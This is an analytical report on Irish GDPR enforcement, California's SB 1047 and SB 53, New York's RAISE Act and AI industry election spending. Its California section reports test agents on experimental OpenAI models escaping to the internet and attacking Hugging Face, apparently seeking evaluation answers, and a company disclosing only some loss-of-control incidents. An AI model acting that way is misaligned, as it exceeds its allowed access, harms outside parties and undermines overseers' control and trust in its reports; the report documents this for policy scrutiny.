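Almost all of the money that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has levied in fines is unpaid, because Irish law doesn't make a fine payable until a court confirms it, and the DPC cannot collect during an appeal. Most of the organisations it has fined have paid, but their fines were small. *Fines*, the DPC's running list, showed a total of €4.038 billion in April 2026. Eleven fines on Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn made up 99.5% of that, and all were under appeal. The oldest, €225 million for WhatsApp, dates from August 2021. Of the €20 million that the DPC had collected, €17 million came from a single Meta fine in 2022. Most of the rest came from banks, public bodies and other organisations in Ireland.

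An appeal is worthwhile for a company even if it expects to lose. If the companies could earn 3% a year on the unpaid fines and owed no interest if they lost, the eleven fines would bring them about €120 million a year, roughly four times the DPC's budget. Any appellant, rich or poor, gets the same benefit. Ireland's own Department of Social Protection has appealed against a €550,000 fine and hasn't paid it either. By contrast, a company fined by the European Commission for breaking competition law has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while it appeals.

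### What the companies' lawyers have gained

LinkedIn appealed in November 2024. The High Court agreed to settle four preliminary questions first, including how closely a judge may review the DPC's decision and whether LinkedIn may introduce new evidence. As of October 2026, the Supreme Court was still to hear an appeal on those questions, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026). Nearly two years after LinkedIn appealed, there had been no hearing on whether it broke the law. The GDPR is new enough that Irish courts had not answered these questions before, and the DPC agreed to take them first, so LinkedIn did not raise them merely to cause delay.

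Meta tried to have the same four questions heard in two of its own appeals, but a judge refused in October 2025. It had also persuaded the High Court to pause another appeal until an EU case ended, but the DPC got the Court of Appeal to reverse that order. In December 2025 Meta went to court over a preliminary draft decision by the DPC, which concerned a user's 2018 complaint and proposed fines of up to €430 million. A judge rejected all of Meta's main arguments in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

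Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) gave TikTok six months to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that this would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the judge put the orders on hold because he found TikTok's evidence of loss "robust" and thought harm to users' rights "far from certain" (Irish Legal News, *High Court*). The Supreme Court dismissed the DPC's appeal in April 2026. In June the High Court upheld the DPC's findings against TikTok but told it to reconsider the suspension (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*). In July the court referred four questions about the GDPR's rules on fines to the EU's Court of Justice, which will probably delay payment of any fine again.

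The companies have mostly lost the cases that have reached a ruling on the substance. Their lawyers have gained them time, and TikTok's lawyers also won a reprieve from the order that would have cost the company most.

The TikTok case also shows how much the DPC depends on what a company tells it. Throughout an inquiry that began in 2021, TikTok said that it stored no European users' data in China and that its staff there only viewed the data remotely. In April 2025, after the DPC had sent its draft to the other regulators, TikTok disclosed that it had discovered in February that some of the data had been on Chinese servers. The DPC had to open a second inquiry, and in November 2025 it inspected TikTok's offices. TikTok's statement may have been an honest mistake, but the DPC had been unable to detect it in more than three years.

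### A small regulator with a wide remit

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had a budget of €11.7 million and 110 staff in 2018. By 2025 it had €29.12 million and 295 staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The companies it regulates grew at least as fast. Meta's revenue rose from $55.8 billion in 2018 to $164.5 billion in 2024. The DPC's 2024 budget of about €28 million equalled little more than an hour and a half of that year's revenue.

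A regulator needs enough staff for its caseload, though it doesn't need to match the revenue of the firms it supervises. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles cases about Irish hospitals, councils and schools as well as the platforms. In 2025 it received 16,160 new cases, up 45% in a year, and closed 11,734. Many complainants had used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of their paperwork. Three of the four large inquiries the DPC finished that year concerned Irish public bodies.

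Those domestic cases help separate the explanations because they were very slow even with no rich opponent, no foreign regulators and no risk to foreign investment. The City of Dublin Education and Training Board reported a data breach in November 2018. It accepted every finding and apologised, but the DPC did not decide the case until June 2025, and the court took until December to confirm an unopposed fine of €125,000. In a case about a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory, the DPC completed its inquiry reports in March 2021 and issued a draft decision in December 2025. The DPC opened its case on Google's use of location data in February 2020 and decided it in September 2026, taking about as long as it did in the Dublin case.

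A shortage of staff or poor internal procedures would be enough to explain six-year investigations, even without the influence of corporate lawyers or Ireland's economic interests, although the large cases may have slowed the small ones by taking up the same staff. Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for about €10 million more for 2026, which would have brought its budget to €39.8 million.

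### The charge that Ireland was unwilling

Noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, have for years accused Ireland of protecting companies it depends on for tax and jobs. Ireland does have that motive, since a small number of multinationals pay much of its corporation tax and thousands of people work at the platforms' Dublin offices. The Irish government also joined Apple in fighting a European Commission order to collect €13 billion in back taxes from the company, a case they lost in 2024. The government's willingness to forgo the money shows that it puts a high value on its reputation with investors.

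The DPC is legally independent of that government, but ministers set its budget. If the DPC was short of money, Ireland could easily have afforded to give it more, so the shortage may itself be a sign of weak political will. The government also appoints the commissioners. In October 2025 it appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had earlier worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, and both groups objected. Her past employment is weak evidence of favouritism, and within a year she was one of three commissioners who fined Google €403 million.

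Better evidence comes from cases in which other countries made the DPC go further than it wanted. In WhatsApp's case, the board required it to find more violations and impose a much higher fine than it had proposed, according to PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*. The board did much the same in the advertising case. Before the record €1.2 billion fine, the DPC had proposed stopping Meta's data transfers to the United States without fining it. These three cases account for €1.8 billion in fines, or 45% of the April 2026 total.

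Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) also sued the European Data Protection Board for ordering it to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data. The DPC argued that the board had no power to demand new investigations, and lost in January 2025. The limits of the board's power were a real legal question, and an overstretched regulator has its own reasons to resist extra work, so the lawsuit may not be as bad as it looks.

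When the DPC asked for more money, it complained of an "unfair" narrative that it was soft on large technology companies, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025). Its defenders can point out that Ireland has issued eight of the ten largest GDPR fines and almost four times the total of second-placed France, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper covered in RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*. That lead is less impressive because the richest companies are based in Ireland and the board pushed up several of the fines. The DPC's recent conduct is a stronger defence. The other regulators accepted its TikTok decision by consensus in 2025, and it has pursued Meta and TikTok through the higher courts. The charge that the DPC is unwilling to act therefore fits its 2021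 drafts better than its cases in 2025 and 2026.

### New deadlines for cross-border cases

In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on how national authorities handle cross-border GDPR cases. It will apply from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. It will also have to send the other regulators a summary of the main issues early on, so they can dispute an investigation's scope before it ends. All countries will use the same rules for accepting complaints and hearing both sides.

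Under these deadlines, the DPC would have had to produce a draft in the advertising case by about August 2020, more than a year before it did. An early summary might also have exposed the disagreement over Meta's contract argument before the DPC based a draft on that argument. But setting a deadline doesn't increase the number of investigators, and a regulator in a hurry may make mistakes that a company can use on appeal, as Microsoft did after its quick trial. The regulation also doesn't change the Irish rule on payment, so companies will still be able to delay paying until their appeals end. For general-purpose AI models, the EU has avoided depending on a single host country by making the AI Office the enforcer.

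## California's frontier AI bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

California, like Ireland, hosts the companies it would have to restrain. In 2024 and 2025 its legislature passed two bills on frontier AI, both by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed the second, SB 53, which asked much less of developers. The author, the governor and most of the companies were the same both times, so comparing the two texts helps to show what the opponents gained.

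### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It also covered versions of these models retrained at a cost of more than $10 million. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

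Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and be able to completely shut down all copies the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a safety plan precise enough for an outsider to check whether it was being followed. Before release it had to test the model and keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026.

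The bill let the state's attorney general sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties, but created no new right for victims to sue. Civil penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

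### How the bill changed before the vote

SB 1047 was amended at least nine times. An early version asked developers to make a "positive safety determination". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains this as a reasonable belief that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Startups and developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, feared the bill would make them responsible for other people's changes. Wiener added the $100 million cost threshold, limited the shutdown duty and later added the $10 million threshold for retrained models.

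Anthropic asked for the largest changes. In July 2024 it offered its support if Wiener removed penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm and dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. In August Wiener largely agreed. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care, and removed criminal penalties for lying to the state. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency replaced the planned regulator. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this.

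The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, and the California legislature had not overridden one in more than four decades.

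### The campaign for and against

OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters against SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should handle risks to national security. Wiener replied that leaving would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Meta said the bill would discourage open-source releases, since developers cannot control what others do with a downloaded model.

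The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator also campaigned against SB 1047. Some opponents warned that developers could go to prison. Wiener called this misleading because the criminal penalty applied only to deliberate lies to the state, but he removed the penalty anyway. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

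Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley, urged Newsom to veto the bill. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical" in their letter. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, separately opposed it.

The bill also had prominent supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers. More than 100 actors and other entertainers signed a separate letter. One of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, was an arm of a group that had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded from a Facebook co-founder's fortune. Wealthy technology donors therefore helped to pay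 for both campaigns, though the companies had far more money to spend.

State lobbying filings do not show how much opponents spent on SB 1047. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their total lobbying payments each quarter and list the bills they lobbied on. It does not require them to break down the total by bill, and a large company may list dozens.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

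In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of how people used it. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and said a state law might be justified, but he wanted it to rest on better evidence.

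A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to models above the same computing threshold and places its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also applies regardless of how people use the model. If his first objection, about dangerous small models, had been his main concern, he should have liked SB 53 even less. His concern about the burden on a large model's ordinary uses better explains why he signed it, because SB 53 requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 could have blocked a release.

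Newsom had warned against overregulating AI in May 2024, before the most intense months of the lobbying campaign. In his veto message, he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Lobbying probably didn't create his doubts, though it may have strengthened them.

### The expert group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, one of the group's three leaders, had publicly opposed the bill and had founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. The other two were Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group published its final report in June 2025. A press release from Wiener's office summarises the report's approach as "trust, but verify".

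Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Each large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. An analysis for the California Assembly called an earlier version of the bill "light-touch" because it required companies to explain their safety practices without setting standards for them.

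| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, plus some retrained versions | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Companies covered | Any developer of such a model | Main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
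| Safety plan | Required before training, with a duty of reasonable care | Required, but the developer chooses its content |
| Unsafe release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
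| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Large computing centres | Must check customers who could train a covered model | No duties |
| Public computing cluster | State to draw up a plan | State to draw up a plan |

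SB 53 is stronger in a few respects. The attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report or a broken promise before anyone is hurt. The computing threshold also counts training after the main run, which avoids the gap Ball found in older rules.

SB 53 also lost some provisions in the legislature. One version would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the comparison in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The expert group had named outside evaluation as one of the main tools for transparency, along with whistleblower protection and publishing information. The law's opening findings repeat the group's point but omit outside evaluation.

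A later analysis by the California Legislature lists more changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Other changes made the bill stricter by lowering the death toll that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and extending the incident reporting rules to developers with lower revenue.

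SB 53 passed the Assembly with 59 votes, 11 more than SB 1047 had received, and passed the Senate by 29 to 8. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI had urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed equivalent federal or European rules, and the final law lets the state accept a federal substitute for its incident reports.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit groups

OpenAI also subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was trying to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company. One recipient was Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored both bills. In August 2025, a few weeks before the final votes on SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said that OpenAI had demanded his private messages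 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and accused it of using the Musk case to intimidate its critics.

Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI therefore had good reason to ask who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode. Another recipient was the San Francisco Foundation, whose *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* had asked the attorney general to investigate OpenAI's handling of its charitable assets.

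Kwon's explanation is reasonable for the questions about Musk's money, but it doesn't fully account for the subpoena to Encode, which also asked for documents about SB 53. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly expressed unease about the subpoenas. They did not stop the bill, but they burdened small groups. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that insurers had refused to cover it because of its dispute with OpenAI. The groups were one-shotters in Galanter's sense, while a few more subpoenas cost OpenAI very little.

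### Alleged breaches of SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without these safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

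This dispute points to a weakness in SB 53. A developer writes the rules it must follow, so if it is accused of breaking them, it can defend itself by explaining what it meant. A vague framework is also harder to break than a precise one. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI a second time, for not publishing promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

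A more serious test came in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking skills, and the agents were apparently looking for the answers to the evaluation. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and they got into five customer datasets. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

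SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this, according to the Office of Emergency Services. An official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Under the law, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Before the late amendments, Wiener's office had said that reportable incidents included major cyberattacks and loss of control, without mentioning injury. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the attack if the law had not required actual harm.

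Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill probably counted a failure of the developer's controls as an incident, but only if it increased the risk of critical harm, which OpenAI could have disputed. The first annual audit might not have finished by July, but an auditor would have had access to unredacted records. According to Mission Local, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

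### The state's lawsuit

Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue over a breach of SB 53. He announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and sued it on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and of misleading the public about its precautions.

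OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the suit targets something "every major AI lab" faces.

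No court has ruled on the claims yet. So far the state's difficulty has been getting information rather than finding lawyers. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, whereas the Irish regulator took years over its large cases. The financial penalties may be small. The law on unfair practices allows $2,500 per violation by each defendant, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court also counted misleading statements to individual customers. Bonta is also asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices and for any profits it made from them, which could cost the company much more.

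### Did money weaken the law?

Comparing the two bills gives some support to the view that lobbying weakened California's regulation of AI. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown duty, ban on unsafe releases and penalties that grow with the size of the model. Companies and investors had fought SB 1047, and the late cuts to SB 53 also favoured them. But the legislature still passed SB 1047 by a wide margin. The companies' arguments needed to persuade only Governor Gavin Newsom, who already had doubts, and there is little evidence that money changed his mind.

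SB 1047 also had real flaws. In 2024 there was no agreed way to measure whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe, and few auditors could have checked a developer's answer. Some academics with no obvious stake in the companies also worried about its effect on open-source models. These were reasons to phase in audits or clarify the standard, but SB 53 dropped both the audits and the standard. Legislators even removed a proposed audit requirement that would have started in 2030, which would have left plenty of time to train auditors.

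The Hugging Face attack has made it harder to call the dangers hypothetical. Calvin argues that SB 1047 would have let the state begin setting up audits and require stronger precautions. Khanna and Lofgren told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks regulation should be federal. The attack suggests that SB 53's reporting rule is too narrow, though it does not prove that SB 1047 would have prevented anything.

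OpenAI now accepts that the law needs strengthening, and in August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request came just after an embarrassing failure, and tougher rules could burden smaller rivals more than OpenAI, as Peltzman's argument would predict. Newsom's office says that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 2027, but only to the definitions of the models and developers it covers. Changing which incidents companies must report will take another bill.

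## New York's RAISE Act and the industry's election spending

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, wanted a weaker bill, as California's Democratic governor had, and signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace most of its text. This time, election money was also involved. A super PAC funded by AI investors was already advertising against Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly and was running for Congress.

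### The bill that legislators passed

The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047. It used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power, and it required a safety plan and repeatable tests. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Unlike SB 1047, it did not require outside audits or the ability to shut models down.

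Companies also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event was clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

The RAISE Act passed 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. This seemed to put New York's legislators in a stronger position than California's, although they rarely override a governor and most belonged to Governor Hochul's party.

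### What changed before the law took effect

A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it. In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, almost word for word. Legislators first refused and then won back several points, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December and the agreed replacement on 27 March 2026. The replacement, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

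| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if they cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Unsafe release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Safety plan | Must include appropriate safeguards | Developer chooses the content but must describe it in detail |
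| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some events that hurt nobody | Within 72 hours, but mostly only after death, injury or major damage |
| Risks from internal use | No regular report | Summary to the state every three months |
| Supervision | Attorney general and emergency services division | New office that can write further rules |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

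The revenue test exempts a company that has raised billions from investors but sells little. Legislators had included models trained on another model's outputs to cover developers such as China's DeepSeek. One person who reviewed Hochul's changes complained to Lapowsky that they "let China off the hook", according to *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*.

New York also adopted California's narrow definition of an incident, so the final law would probably not have required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face either. The original bill might have, because it counted a model acting on its own as an incident.

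The final law goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and the period starts once they have good reason to believe one has happened. The new office, DIGIT, is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it may be able to fix some gaps without a new law. Large developers must register with DIGIT and pay its costs, which should make its budget less dependent on politicians than that of Ireland's privacy regulator.

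DIGIT is still very small. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). If DIGIT writes detailed rules before it has engineers, it will depend heavily on the developers' advice.

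### Who wanted the changes

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which had both fought SB 1047, backed a campaign for a veto of the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. Alphabet and Meta also lobbied on the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Universities joined the campaign against it, according to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, while more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign it unchanged.

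Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC, an industry association, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Both wanted changes to the bill, and Tech:NYC had asked for a law closer to California's. Bores had also held a fundraiser for Hochul, which raised $250,000. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had left the bill on her desk for months to collect money from both sides. Her spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations have "no impact on government decisions".

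Hochul's own explanation was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is a fair criticism of phrases like "unreasonable risk", and using California's definitions spares companies from following two sets. Hochul had also blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI, so she may have had doubts before the campaign began.

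Hochul's first proposal apparently went further than Tech:NYC wanted. Lapowsky's sources said the association had preferred some of the original wording to SB 53's. If so, she was not simply doing what the local industry asked, though the sources were anonymous and at least some of them disliked her changes.

Both sides claimed success. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's author in the state Senate, called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it showed that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

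### Two rival networks and Meta

The super PAC that attacked Bores belongs to a network called Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. The network wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million. These four people supplied more than 99% of the money, which is close to Olson's extreme case of an interest so concentrated that its members hardly need to organise.

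In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). No one can confirm that total from federal filings because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Such a group can still run ads about a candidate's record on AI if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat", according to NOTUS.

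A second network, Public First, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to block state laws without adequate national ones in place. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, but paying for a network's other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC network.

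Anthropic is also a frontier developer, so the contest between the networks was partly between competing companies. The total spent by "the AI industry" is therefore a poor measure of opposition to regulation.

Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports state candidates who favour AI development. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, put Meta's spending at $1.9 million by June 2026, compared with $26.3 million for Leading the Future and $18.9 million for Public First. The tracker relies heavily on federal filings, so it may miss much of what Meta spent on state races.

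### The Fairshake model

AI donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the industry's main super PAC network, Fairshake, raised a huge fund and spent it attacking candidates who favoured strict crypto rules and supporting friendly ones in both parties. Crypto groups took credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of the industry, lost his Senate seat in Ohio. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website.

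Leading the Future followed much of this plan. Like Public First, it has one arm for Democratic races and another for Republican ones. It raised its money early and announced that it would spend heavily, which gave politicians time to worry about becoming targets.

Leading the Future's advertisements don't always discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one that called Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The group's Republican arm spent about $372,000 to air it, and Gober won his primary. Because the ad didn't raise AI regulation, his victory doesn't show that Texas voters wanted less of it.

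### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat Jerry Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

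Leading the Future attacked the RAISE Act in its first ad, more than six months before the vote. It claimed the bill would "crush innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe", and objected to state regulators controlling AI.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly. Lasher had once worked for Nadler and had his endorsement, a considerable advantage in a district Nadler had represented for decades. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either man. Leading the Future defeated Bores, but the seat went to someone with similar views on AI regulation.

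It is hard to tell whether the attacks decided the result. They may have persuaded some voters, but they also made Bores better known and attracted nearly twice as much money to his side. The candidates all competed in the same city at the same time, so there was no similar group of voters who had not seen the ads. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), one critic of the industry noted that Leading the Future had not celebrated the defeat, and inferred that the group knew it was not responsible. This is weak evidence, since the group might have had other reasons to keep quiet.

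### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, in a campaign in which AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, combined this spending with the crypto industry's much larger total. By the next morning, twelve competitive races had a declared winner, and the side that the two industries' super PACs backed had lost nine of them. These super PACs had spent $74.7 million on losing campaigns and $28.3 million on winning ones.

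Most of the money spent on the losing side came from crypto. About 86% of it went to the Ohio Senate race, where Brown returned to office despite $64 million of crypto spending against him. The AI groups in White's list placed a much smaller set of bets, some of them during the primaries.

| Race | AI group and candidate | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1 million | Lost |
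| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), primary | $509,000 | Lost |
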